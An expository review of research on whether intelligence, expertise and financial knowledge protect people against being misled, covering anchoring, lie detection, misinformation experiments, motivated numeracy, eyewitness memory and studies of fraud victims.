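Specialist knowledge, as distinct from general intelligence, may give people only limited protection against being misled in their own field. For *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale took business students and local estate agents around a real house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them a thick packet of information about it, varying the asking price. Each extra $1,000 on the asking price raised the agents' valuations by about $410 and the students' by about $480, according to Daniel Kahneman's summary in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents denied it.

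An asking price normally carries some information about what a house is worth, so it is not foolish to give it some weight. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested the effect of a number that carried no information about the decision. German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants first said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five.

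Anchoring is one of the safer findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reproduced it easily in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, which repeated a set of classic experiments in 36 samples, though few if any of the participants were experts in what they were judging. The evidence on experts is more limited. The dice experiment had only about fifty participants, but a larger experiment with real judges found a similar effect. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US magistrate judges to set damages in an injury case. Some first had to rule on a baseless claim that the damages fell below a $75,000 legal minimum. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

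Asking prices had a smaller effect in real home sales than in Northcraft and Neale's experiment with estate agents. Bucchianeri and Minson (2013) analysed more than 14,000 sales for *A Homeowner's Dilemma* and estimated that setting the asking price 10% to 20% too high raised the sale price by less than $200. Buyers in a real market can compare houses, get a survey and walk away, none of which the agents in the experiment could do.

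Philosophers have also done poorly on tests of consistency. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked people to judge dilemmas such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The order of the questions affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers found the effect again, even among philosophers told to think carefully first. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists on five biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

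These experiments show that experts can be biased about their own subject, but not that expertise is useless against a deceiver. The asking prices in Tucson were all within about 12% of the house's appraised value. An agent would presumably reject a price three times that value, while a student might not.

### Telling liars from honest people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements as true but only 47% of the lies as lies. In signal detection terms, their ability to discriminate (d′) was about 0.2, compared with 1.1 for Ruth and Tom with their headlines, and they leaned towards belief (c = −0.18).

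Professionals detect lies only slightly better than other people. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) put average accuracy at 55.5% for police officers, judges, psychologists and others whose work involves judging honesty, and at 54.2% for students and other members of the public. Neither education nor experience had any appreciable relation to accuracy. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) found that, after allowing for luck, people hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, though they did differ in how trusting they were. If so, there is almost no difference in skill for intelligence to explain.

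Critics usually object that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce visible signs, since a student lying about whether she liked a film has much less to fear than a murder suspect. In *Detecting True Lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 British police officers clips of suspects in real interviews, and the officers were right about 65% of the time. No students watched the same clips, so the higher score may have come from the clips rather than the officers' training. There is also evidence against the objection. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) found that lies were about as detectable from behaviour when the liar was highly motivated as when he was not.

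A more serious limitation of most of these studies is that people could only watch. A detective can ask questions and check the answers. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) tested a way of questioning suspects in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, using 82 Swedish police trainees and a staged theft from a briefcase. They taught half the trainees to ask for a full account before revealing evidence, such as the suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. An innocent suspect would usually mention having touched the briefcase, while a guilty one tended to avoid the subject or deny it. The trained group judged 85% of suspects correctly, and the untrained group 56%. The technique depends on the suspect not knowing what evidence the interviewer has.

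## Experiments on telling true claims from false ones

In a headline experiment, people judge whether each of a series of true and false news headlines is accurate. Because every headline has a right answer, researchers can measure how well people judge, not just how much their opinions change. For *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Mubashir Sultan and his colleagues pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments of this kind, with 256,337 judgements from 11,561 people.

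Participants were right 67.87% of the time. They did about equally well on true and false headlines, so they had no overall leaning towards belief or doubt. Their discrimination ability (d′) was 1.19, slightly better than Ruth's and Tom's in the invented example. The table shows how discrimination and leaning varied.

| Comparison | Difference in discrimination ability | Difference in leaning towards "true" |
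|---|---|---|
| More analytic and less analytic people | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older and younger people | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More educated and less educated people | +0.07 (could be zero) | +0.10 |
| Republicans and Democrats | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Headlines that suit the reader's politics and headlines that don't | +0.10 (could be zero) | +0.29 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar headlines | +0.16 (could be zero) | +1.03 |

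The figures for analytic thinking, age and education compare a person one standard deviation above average with a person one standard deviation below. The first ranks above roughly 84% of people, and the second above roughly 16%.

Analytic thinking made the most difference to skill. If we turn the estimates back into percentages, the more analytic person would believe about 74% of true headlines and 19% of false ones, while the less analytic person would believe 69% and 36%. The more analytic person therefore accepts about half as many falsehoods, without rejecting more of the truth. (These percentages describe a typical person judging a typical headline, so they come out a little better than the raw scores.)

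This advantage is substantial, but it may partly reflect intelligence or numeracy, because analytic thinking was measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Attention may matter too. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk beat those recruited through Lucid by 0.60, almost as large as the difference for analytic thinking. Sultan and colleagues suggest that Lucid's participants may have clicked through more quickly or had less practice with such tasks.

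### Education, age and familiarity

Education had no credible effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones. The estimate was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13, and even an effect of 0.13 would add only about two correct answers per hundred. More educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The estimates imply that they would believe about five more true headlines per hundred than less educated people, and two more false ones.

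*Educated but easily fooled*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary of the study, describes educated people as just as likely to fall for misinformation as anyone else, but *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) lists education among the traits associated with less belief in misinformation. Both could be right, because Sultan and colleagues estimated the effect of education among people who were equally analytic. If educated people are more analytic on average, whether because college made them so or because analytic people go to college, that advantage appears in the model as an effect of analytic thinking. In a simple comparison of graduates with non-graduates, it would appear as an effect of education. The model also used only three levels of schooling and did not include what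 people had studied.

Older people were better than younger people at telling true headlines from false, and more doubtful in general. This may be because they know more, though nobody has tested that explanation properly, and older people who take part in online studies are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age. Even so, Van der Linden and colleagues note that people over 65 share more false information on social media than younger adults do, possibly because they trust the news more or aren't thinking about accuracy when they share.

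Familiarity has the largest figure in the table, a shift of 1.03. With a shift of that size, someone who believed 20% of unfamiliar false headlines would believe about 57% of familiar ones. Only six of the experiments asked about familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports of what they had seen before. But other experiments have created familiarity by repeating statements, and van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition makes claims seem truer even when they contradict what people already know. Earlier research cited by Sultan and colleagues found this effect at different levels of cognitive ability, so deceivers can use repetition to make false claims seem truer to intelligent people too.

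### Are clever partisans more biased?

People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this partisan leaning was stronger in more analytic thinkers (about 0.37) than in less analytic ones (0.21). Sultan and colleagues call this pattern motivated reflection.

More analytic people were still much harder to fool. The estimates imply that the more analytic person would believe about 24% of false headlines that suited their side and 14% of those that didn't. The less analytic person would believe about 40% and 32%, so they would be fooled more often by headlines that didn't suit their side than the more analytic person would be by headlines that did. Some of the partisan difference may reflect familiarity rather than bias, since people probably see more news that suits their side.

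Kahan and colleagues, whose theory predicts that able people will be more partisan, had tested it in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They asked some participants to interpret the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Someone who looks only at the raw counts could conclude that it works, because the 223 users who got better far outnumber both the 75 users who got worse and the 107 non-users who got better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether crime rose or fell in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun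 debate.

The problem was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. In the skin-cream version, people who scored higher on a nine-question test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, whatever their politics. In the gun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer fit their politics. Among people who got seven numeracy questions right, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They think numerate people accepted the tempting answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic only when they didn't.

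The gap widened because more numerate people did better on welcome results. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate conservatives by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate liberals by 32. When it was unwelcome, they still led by 3 and 11 points, although these leads were too small to distinguish from chance. So even in the original experiment, numeracy did not make people easier to mislead.

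The result was also imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, and only about one participant in ten got seven or more numeracy questions right.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An early attempt to repeat the experiment, with 66 students, failed. A guest post on Kahan's project website questioned whether such a study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needed a large sample of typical Americans.

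Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave the same numbers to 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel. They had first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel met the earlier objections. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, which showed a partisan bias. But numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones (coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111).

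On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite. The partisan gap was 19 points among people in the lower half for numeracy and 2 points among those in the upper half, though this difference could have been due to chance. Only taxation leaned in the direction Kahan predicted, and that result could also have been due to chance.

Persson and colleagues ran another large replication in 2021, after registering their plan in advance. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), who include some of the same researchers, describe it as a failure to replicate, but Stagnaro and colleagues class its findings as mixed.

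Results elsewhere depend on the topic and on how researchers define bias. Strömbäck and colleagues gave similar tables to about 1,200 Swedes. More numerate people were less biased about whether refugees raise crime, but more biased about whether gender quotas hurt company profits. In the United States, Baker and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* that numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer confirmed their views. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, found no motivated numeracy among 1,000 adults when they sorted people by political identity, but did find it when they sorted people by their existing views on gun control.

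Yu and Opfer's second result is consistent with the effect having more to do with prior beliefs than with group loyalty. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, also saw people rely on what they already believed. They showed 1,500 Americans tables about topics such as masks and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans interpreted them almost identically. But when a table compared the symptoms of COVID-19 and flu, 86% of answers were that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, even though the data showed this in only one of the table's two versions. However, Stagnaro and colleagues found that numerate people did not rely more on their prior beliefs than others did.

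In surveys, knowledgeable people on opposite sides disagree more than less knowledgeable people do. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) reports this for attitudes to immigration. But such surveys can't show whether knowledge causes the disagreement. A person who follows politics closely will learn both more facts and what her side thinks, even if she doesn't use the facts to defend its views.

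Smarter people do not appear to be more biased as a general rule. The best replication found no sign of this, and the experiments with news headlines found only a small effect, which Sultan and colleagues advise treating with caution. There is also little sign that ability reliably removes partisan bias. Stagnaro and colleagues found that it was about equally strong in more and less numerate people. These results are closer to Stanovich's view that clever partisans are about as biased as other partisans than to Kahan's view that they are more biased. Clever people make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes they do make still tend to favour their own side.

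The way data are presented may help people more than talent does. When Yu and Opfer showed the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, people's accuracy rose by 75%, whether or not the data suited their politics.

### Profound nonsense and conspiracy theories

Researchers study who sees depth in nonsense by asking people to rate the profundity of sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The meta-analysis that Dolan describes pooled 46 such experiments with more than 13,600 participants, most of them in Canada and the United States. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection rated the sentences as less profound. Higher scores for verbal intelligence and arithmetic were also associated with lower ratings, but less strongly.

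People who rate nonsense sentences as profound may just tend to give high ratings. Those who liked the nonsense also gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and mundane statements. Ratings of nonsense alone therefore can't distinguish poor judgement from this response bias.

The same meta-analysis found that people with a greater taste for nonsense tend to believe more conspiracy theories. This suggests that less able people may also believe more of them, but the evidence is indirect. Two traits can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. For example, height and wealth might both correlate with success at basketball even if tall people were no richer than short ones. The link between a taste for nonsense and conspiracy belief could also arise because some people trust their intuition more, whatever their ability.

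### False suggestions and eyewitness memory

In headline experiments, people know that they are looking for falsehoods. Experiments on eyewitness memory put people in a position more like that of a real victim. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave Chinese students an altered account of an event. In such an experiment, a thief might carry a spanner in the original event and a screwdriver in the account.

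Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect*, reviewed nine studies of adults that reported 23 associations between a cognitive ability and resistance to false details. In 21 of them, people with more of the ability were less susceptible. Better short-term memory and perception were associated with lower susceptibility, as were higher scores on most measures of intelligence and reasoning. The two exceptions were tests of verbal intelligence or verbal reasoning.

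This tally is weaker evidence than it appears. Zhu and colleagues' study supplied 11 of the 23 associations, and most of the other studies also used students. The studies measured false memories in such different ways that the reviewers could not combine the results into an average effect. Some were small, including one with 38 participants, and small studies would not normally detect modest effects so consistently. The review covered only published articles and dropped two that gave no statistics on ability, so null results may well be missing.

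Ability could protect a witness in two ways. She may notice and store more detail, leaving no gap for a false detail to fill. She may also be better at remembering where a detail came from, and realise she read about the screwdriver but never saw it. Neither would make her immune. Brassil and colleagues mention people who can recall almost every day of their own lives but still accepted false details in these experiments.

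Knowledge can even make people easier to mislead. Children are usually more suggestible than adults, but they are sometimes less so because they know less about how events normally go and are less likely to fill gaps in a memory with what they expect. An expert has many more such expectations about events in her own field. A deceiver who supplied the detail she expected might find her easier to mislead than a novice, although the review did not include tests of experts.

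### What headline tests leave out

In headline experiments, nobody is trying to fool the participants or changing the headlines in response to their answers. Researchers mostly take false headlines from fact-checking organisations, so the tests leave out the most successful falsehoods, which nobody has caught. Sultan and colleagues found that people discriminated better between true and false headlines (by 0.44) when they could see which outlet a headline came from. The outlet is a sensible clue, but a forger could copy a newspaper's name and layout. Sultan and colleagues cite other research in which official-looking websites swayed even professors.

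Headline tests can also mark people correct when they have been misled. Early in 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, and the story became the most shared on Facebook that quarter. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the headline was technically true, although there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him. A participant who rated the headline true would get a point, even if she also concluded that the vaccine was deadly.

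The setup could distort the results in either direction. Participants lose nothing by being wrong, so some may judge carelessly. But the experimenter has also told everyone to look for falsehoods, and about half the headlines are false, far more than in most people's news. On Stanovich's account, analytic thinking should work best when people are prompted like this.

All 31 experiments used American participants and English headlines. The partisan findings are probably the least safe to apply elsewhere, because American politics has two dominant parties and the analysis left out anyone who supported neither.

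## Surveys and long-running studies of fraud victims

To learn who loses money to fraud, which headline experiments can't show, researchers compare victims with non-victims. The claim that financial knowledge does not protect people comes from one such comparison, the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). Researchers telephoned 165 people known to have lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly selected non-victims over 45. They expected the investment fraud victims to know less about finance than the non-victims, but the victims knew more.

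| Group | Correct answers to eight finance questions | College degree |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud victims | 57.75% | 68.57% |
| Non-victims who were likely investors | 48.29% | not given |
| All non-victims | 41.00% | 37.24% |
| Lottery fraud victims | 31.53% | 23.66% |

The study's text reports that the investment victims outscored non-victims by "almost 27" percentage points and likely investors by "almost 20". Its table gives about 17 and 9, and the scores for the eight questions average to the table's figures. The true lead over likely investors is less than one question out of eight, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

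The victims' advantage was mostly in knowing about financial products. For example, 73% of them knew that mutual funds do not guarantee a return, compared with 55% of the likely investors. A smaller share of victims than of likely investors (34% versus 38%) correctly answered whether spreading money across investments reduces risk. Knowing that would matter more to someone about to put her savings into one scheme.

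### Why the victims knew more

The researchers offer three explanations. One is that victims had useful knowledge but did not apply it when they needed it, as Stanovich would expect. Another is the "expert snare", in which a fraudster praises the victim's expertise so that she is embarrassed to ask basic questions. They favour the third, that understanding bonds and mutual funds is a different skill from recognising how fraudsters persuade people.

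There is some indirect support for the expert snare. Investment victims said more often than the likely investors that they relied on their own experience and knowledge. But the researchers also analysed 128 calls from fraudsters, recorded by investigators who had taken over victims' phone lines. The expert snare is not among the 13 common tactics they list, and the most frequent was dangling the prospect of wealth. To test their favoured explanation, the researchers had drafted questions about how people would respond to a fraudulent pitch, but they cut them because the survey was too long.

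The study also has flaws that could have produced the result. A call centre for fraud victims supplied the victims' names from lists that were not random. Among the people the researchers contacted, 78.1% of non-victims refused to take part, compared with 50.2% of investment victims and 58.8% of lottery victims. The researchers may be right that this shows victims are more willing to listen to strangers, but it also means that the non-victims in the study were an unusual group, the fifth or so who agreed to answer 79 questions. The victims also took the quiz after the fraud, so some may have learned about investing from the fraudster or while trying to work out what had happened to their money.

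The group of likely investors was also a poor control. People qualified by meeting any two of five criteria, including having a degree and earning more than $75,000, so a well-paid graduate who had never bought a share would qualify.

Other studies of known victims have found the same split between types of fraud. In a 2010 survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, investment fraud victims were more likely than the public to have attended college and to earn at least $50,000, while lottery fraud victims were less likely to. A later AARP study compared investment fraud victims with other investors, a fairer control group. One difference was that 60% of victims counted acquiring money among life's most important achievements, compared with 41% of investors in general.

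### Education and losses in the general population

Surveys of the general public show a different pattern. In the FINRA Foundation's survey of 1,004 American adults, 22% of people without a high school diploma said they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year, compared with 11% of college graduates (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026, *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*). The rate was 19% among people earning less than $50,000 and 10% among those earning $100,000 or more.

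People with less education or income reported fewer suspicious messages, so greater exposure does not seem to explain their higher losses. However, people can only report messages they suspected, so someone who still believes that a caller was from her bank will leave that call out.

The survey alone is not strong evidence about education. Its cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or take the survey, was 2.3%. Relatively few American adults lack a high school diploma, so the 22% figure is probably based on about a hundred people or fewer. The comparison also does not separate education from income.

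Before mentioning fraud, Fontes and colleagues asked survey respondents whether they would invest in an opportunity that promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return" for five years. No legitimate investment can offer this, so the researchers counted everyone who would definitely or probably invest as having missed the warning signs. By this measure, 63% missed them. Investors missed them more often than non-investors (72% against 52%), and people earning over $100,000 missed them more often than those earning under $50,000 (74% against 58%).

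Some of these people may have accepted the guarantee as a premise of the question. If it were true, $10,000 would grow to about $30,500 without any risk, and it would be foolish to refuse. The word "promises" in the question leaves room for doubt, but the question includes no seller's name or anything else people could check. Investors may also have said yes more often because they have money to invest and are used to investing it. People with high incomes were the most willing to accept the offer but among the least likely to have lost money to fraud. This fits this reading, although most of those losses may have had nothing to do with investments.

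A better test would have mixed genuine offers with fraudulent ones, to separate poor judgement from a general willingness to invest. Still, a knowledgeable investor should be suspicious of such a guarantee in almost any setting, and fewer than three in ten investors held back.

### Noticing fraud and falling for it

The National Financial Capability Study, which surveyed 25,539 American adults in 2024, allows a fairer comparison. Of the 3,689 people who said that a fraudster had targeted them in the past year and reported whether they had lost money, 1,644 said they had. *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (2026) reports that those who scored higher on a seven-question finance test were less likely to have lost money, after adjusting for income and several other characteristics. The odds ratio was 0.76, apparently for each standard deviation in knowledge, which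 would reduce a 45% chance of losing money to about 38%.

This suggests modest protection, but people who know about finance may also notice more of the attempts that fail. Ibrushi, Palacios Diaz and Wang (2026), in *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance*, used the same survey and found that more financially literate people were both less likely to be victims and more aware of attempted scams. Their greater awareness could make the protection look larger than it is. In an invented example, fraudsters approach 100 financially literate people and 100 less literate people, and take money from ten in each group. If 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second notice the attempt, including all the victims, the loss rate among those who noticed is 25% in the first group and 50% in the second. Literacy then seems to halve the risk, even though each group had the same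 number of victims.

*Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2019) has a similar problem. It uses a survey that asked 5,698 Americans whether anyone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission in the past five years. People who scored one standard deviation higher on financial knowledge were 3 percentage points more likely to say yes. Engels and colleagues interpret a yes as successful detection, so they conclude that financial knowledge helps people detect fraud. But other researchers have counted a yes to nearly the same question as a sign that the person was a victim, and on that interpretation the same result would mean that knowledge makes people more likely to be defrauded.

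Their interpretation assumes that everyone is about equally likely to be a target. That seems doubtful, since 57% of people with all eight ordinary financial products in the survey said yes, compared with 15% of people with none. But Engels and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people reported more fraud whether they had many products or few, so exposure through products is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wei, Peng and Wu (*Financial literacy and fraud detection*, 2021) also found that detection increased with financial literacy in China. Neither result is much evidence about who believes a fraudster's story, because a thief who copies a card at a petrol station doesn't need to persuade its owner.

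A Spanish study of 6,207 people, *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)*, looked separately at who received fraudulent emails and who had unauthorised payments taken from their accounts. People with more financial knowledge were more likely to report having received a fraudulent email, perhaps because they were better at recognising one. They were neither more nor less likely to report an unauthorised payment. People who owned more financial products reported more of both.

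DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, asked 1,268 people over 50 about particular kinds of fraud, as part of the long-running Health and Retirement Study. Neither financial literacy nor education was consistently related to becoming a victim. More financially literate people were less likely to have invested after a call or email from a stranger, but more likely to have invested after a seminar that came with a free meal.

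That contrast rests on very few people. Only about 11 had invested with a stranger who contacted them, and about 33 had invested after a free-meal seminar. DeLiema and colleagues also counted everyone in the second group as a victim of investment fraud. Some of these seminars sell legitimate, if sometimes expensive, products, so a literate person who bought a sound investment at one would have been counted as a fraud victim.

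The Health and Retirement Study interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers can measure a trait before a fraud happens. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 304 participants from 2018 to 2022. Education did not predict who would report a fraud, but only 19 people did, so the data could not rule out a sizeable effect. With each extra year of schooling, the odds of reporting a fraud could have been anything from 7% lower to 43% higher.

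### Mental decline and overconfidence

Older people may lose some protection from fraud as their cognitive abilities decline. *The causes and consequences of financial fraud among older Americans* (Gamble, Boyle and colleagues, 2014) draws on a study of ageing at Rush University in Chicago that gives participants 19 cognitive tests every year. Among 211 people whose scores had been falling, a decline one standard deviation faster was associated with 33% higher odds of reporting a fraud, which would raise a 10% chance to about 13%. The result was only marginally significant, as just 21 of the 211 people reported a fraud.

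Faster decline was more clearly related to susceptibility to scams, as measured by a questionnaire with items such as difficulty ending a phone call. A one-standard-deviation difference in decline had about the same effect as being 4.7 years older. But the questionnaire measures habits and beliefs that might help a scammer, not whether people have lost money.

Gamble and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence makes people more likely to be defrauded, using 787 participants without dementia, 93 of whom had reported being victims of fraud. Participants answered nine finance questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 ("not at all confident") to 3 ("extremely confident"). Their overconfidence score was the sum of the ratings for their wrong answers, so someone who gave three wrong answers and rated their confidence in each as 2 would score 6. Each additional 3.6 points,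 or one standard deviation, was associated with 26% higher odds of having been a victim. For a typical participant, that is an increase in probability from about 12% to about 14%.

Neither knowledge nor confidence predicted fraud by itself, and neither did education. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that financial knowledge protects against fraud.

Other studies compute overconfidence differently and get different results.

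| Study | What counts as overconfidence | Relation to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble and colleagues | Total confidence in wrong answers | Victims scored higher |
| *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* | Self-rated knowledge minus test score, after putting both on the same scale | None overall, but higher odds of loss among people interested in financial advice from AI |
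| *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)* | Above-average self-rating with a below-average test score | None with becoming a victim |

All three measures mix how confident people are with how little they know. By the first method, a woman who gets eight of the nine questions right and is extremely confident about every answer scores 3. A man who gets three right and is only a little confident about each scores 6, so he counts as twice as overconfident. In the 2024 survey, people who rated their own knowledge highly tended to lose money less often, as did people who scored well on the test. The second method subtracts one of these scores from the other, so it may have cancelled out two separate signs of protection.

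Overconfidence in later life is still plausible. Htun, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Decision‐Making, Financial Literacy, and Cognitive Function*, studied 1,440 Australians in their sixties. Those who did better on memory, reasoning and other cognitive tests also knew more about finance, but they did not rate their knowledge any higher. Tested and self-rated knowledge correlated at only 0.29. People whose financial knowledge fades along with their memory may therefore still think they know as much as ever. The study measured everyone only once, so it could not show whether this happens.

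Other evidence suggests that many victims had some idea of the danger. In Leguizamon and colleagues' study, people who felt more vulnerable about their finances in 2018 were more likely to report a later fraud, with 62% higher odds for each extra point on a 13-point scale. Being defrauded can also reduce confidence. Fontes and colleagues found that 42% of people who had recently lost money were confident that they could spot fraud, compared with 76% of everyone else. A survey that measures confidence only after the fraud could therefore miss earlier overconfidence.

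*Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025) looked instead at whether investors behaved in ways typical of fraud victims. Overconfident investors took more risks and had more faith in market regulation, while financially literate investors traded more often and held more of their money in shares. Oddly, the overconfident investors were the ones who favoured background checks on investment professionals. The study did not measure whether any of these habits led to investors being defrauded.

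### Victims who do not say so

The 2006 study measured how often people already known to have lost money to fraud would admit it. Between 20% and 60% of them did, depending on how the question was worded.

Some victims don't know they are victims, as when an investor thinks a fraudulent fund just had bad luck. Others know but are ashamed. Rand and colleagues cite a survey in which over two thirds of fraud victims had told friends or family, but only 35% had told the authorities. Nearly half of those who hadn't told the authorities thought it would make no difference.

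Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Kieffer and Mottola (2018) cite estimates that 4% to 14% of people fall victim to financial fraud, and think these are probably too low. In the Health and Retirement Study, the standard question is whether a person has been a victim of fraud in the past five years. The share who said yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022, but Leguizamon and colleagues point out that some people may have counted failed attempts. Complaints to the authorities miss even more fraud. According to *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud*, Americans reported losing $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024, while estimates of the true total go as high as $196 billion.

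Some groups may under-report fraud more than others, which would distort comparisons between them. Suppose that fraudsters deceive 15% of less knowledgeable people and 5% of more knowledgeable people. If 20% of victims in the first group admit it and 60% in the second, a survey will find 3% in each, and knowledge will appear to make no difference. If experts are instead more ashamed of having been fooled, and so admit it less often, a survey could overstate how much knowledge protects people.

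Gamble and colleagues may have found a similar pattern with age. Their older participants seemed more susceptible on the questionnaire but reported fewer frauds, perhaps because they were less aware of them or less willing to admit them. Researchers at Rush later avoided this problem by staging their own scam, which the next section describes.

### Types of fraud, exposure and the size of losses

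The studies disagree partly because they cover different frauds. A fake lottery win appeals most to people who need money, and the lottery victims in the 2006 study were poorer than the non-victims and more worried about paying for basic necessities. Investment fraudsters need people with savings, who tend to be better educated. So investment victims could be more educated than non-victims, and lottery victims less educated, even if education had no effect on how easily people were deceived.

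In the 2006 figures, taken at face value, graduates had nearly four times the odds of non-graduates of being investment fraud victims. For exposure to explain this, graduates would need to hear nearly four times as many pitches if they were as likely as non-graduates to accept each one, and more than seven times as many if they were half as likely. The first figure seems possible, since many people have nothing to invest, and the investment victims were also more likely to go to free investment seminars. The second is harder to believe, though the non-random lists may have exaggerated the difference between graduates and non-graduates.

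The surveys also count large and small losses equally. Every victim in the 2006 study had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost more than $1 million, whereas the FINRA Foundation survey counted a loss of any size. Investment scams were the costliest type of fraud reported to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, at $4.6 billion, according to Rand and colleagues. Educated people could therefore fall for fraud less often than others but lose more money when they do.

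A smaller loss can do more harm than a larger one. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, expects losses to hurt people with little financial cushion the most. For example, a cleaner who loses $500 may be unable to pay the rent, while a retired surgeon may still be able to pay her bills after losing $50,000. The bank also distinguishes between experiencing a fraud and ending up with a loss, since some victims get their money back.

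## Simulated scams and phishing sent to unsuspecting people

In a simulated scam, researchers contact people under a false identity and record how they respond. This gives stronger evidence than asking people about past frauds. Everyone receives the same attempt, so unequal exposure can't explain who falls for it, and the results don't depend on people recognising or admitting that they were fooled.

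Researchers can't take people's savings, so they count smaller steps, such as clicking a link or giving out personal details. Some people who take the first step would stop before losing anything.

### A fictitious government agency

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated scam targeting 644 members of the Rush University study of ageing, whose average age was 85.6. In late 2021 the researchers sent them letters from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" about suspicious activity that could affect their Social Security and Medicare benefits. An agent also tried to phone each person twice.

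More than two thirds neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter. Another 15.1% spoke to the agent but were sceptical, for example asking what the task force was or refusing to cooperate. The remaining 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three quarters of them gave personal information. This group made up just over half of the 203 people who spoke to the agent.

| | Did not engage | Sceptical | Trusting |
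|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Financial literacy (% correct) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Had reported being a fraud victim | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The trusting group had slightly more schooling than the sceptical group, though the difference could easily be chance. But it knew less about finance and was less aware of scams, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on each measure.

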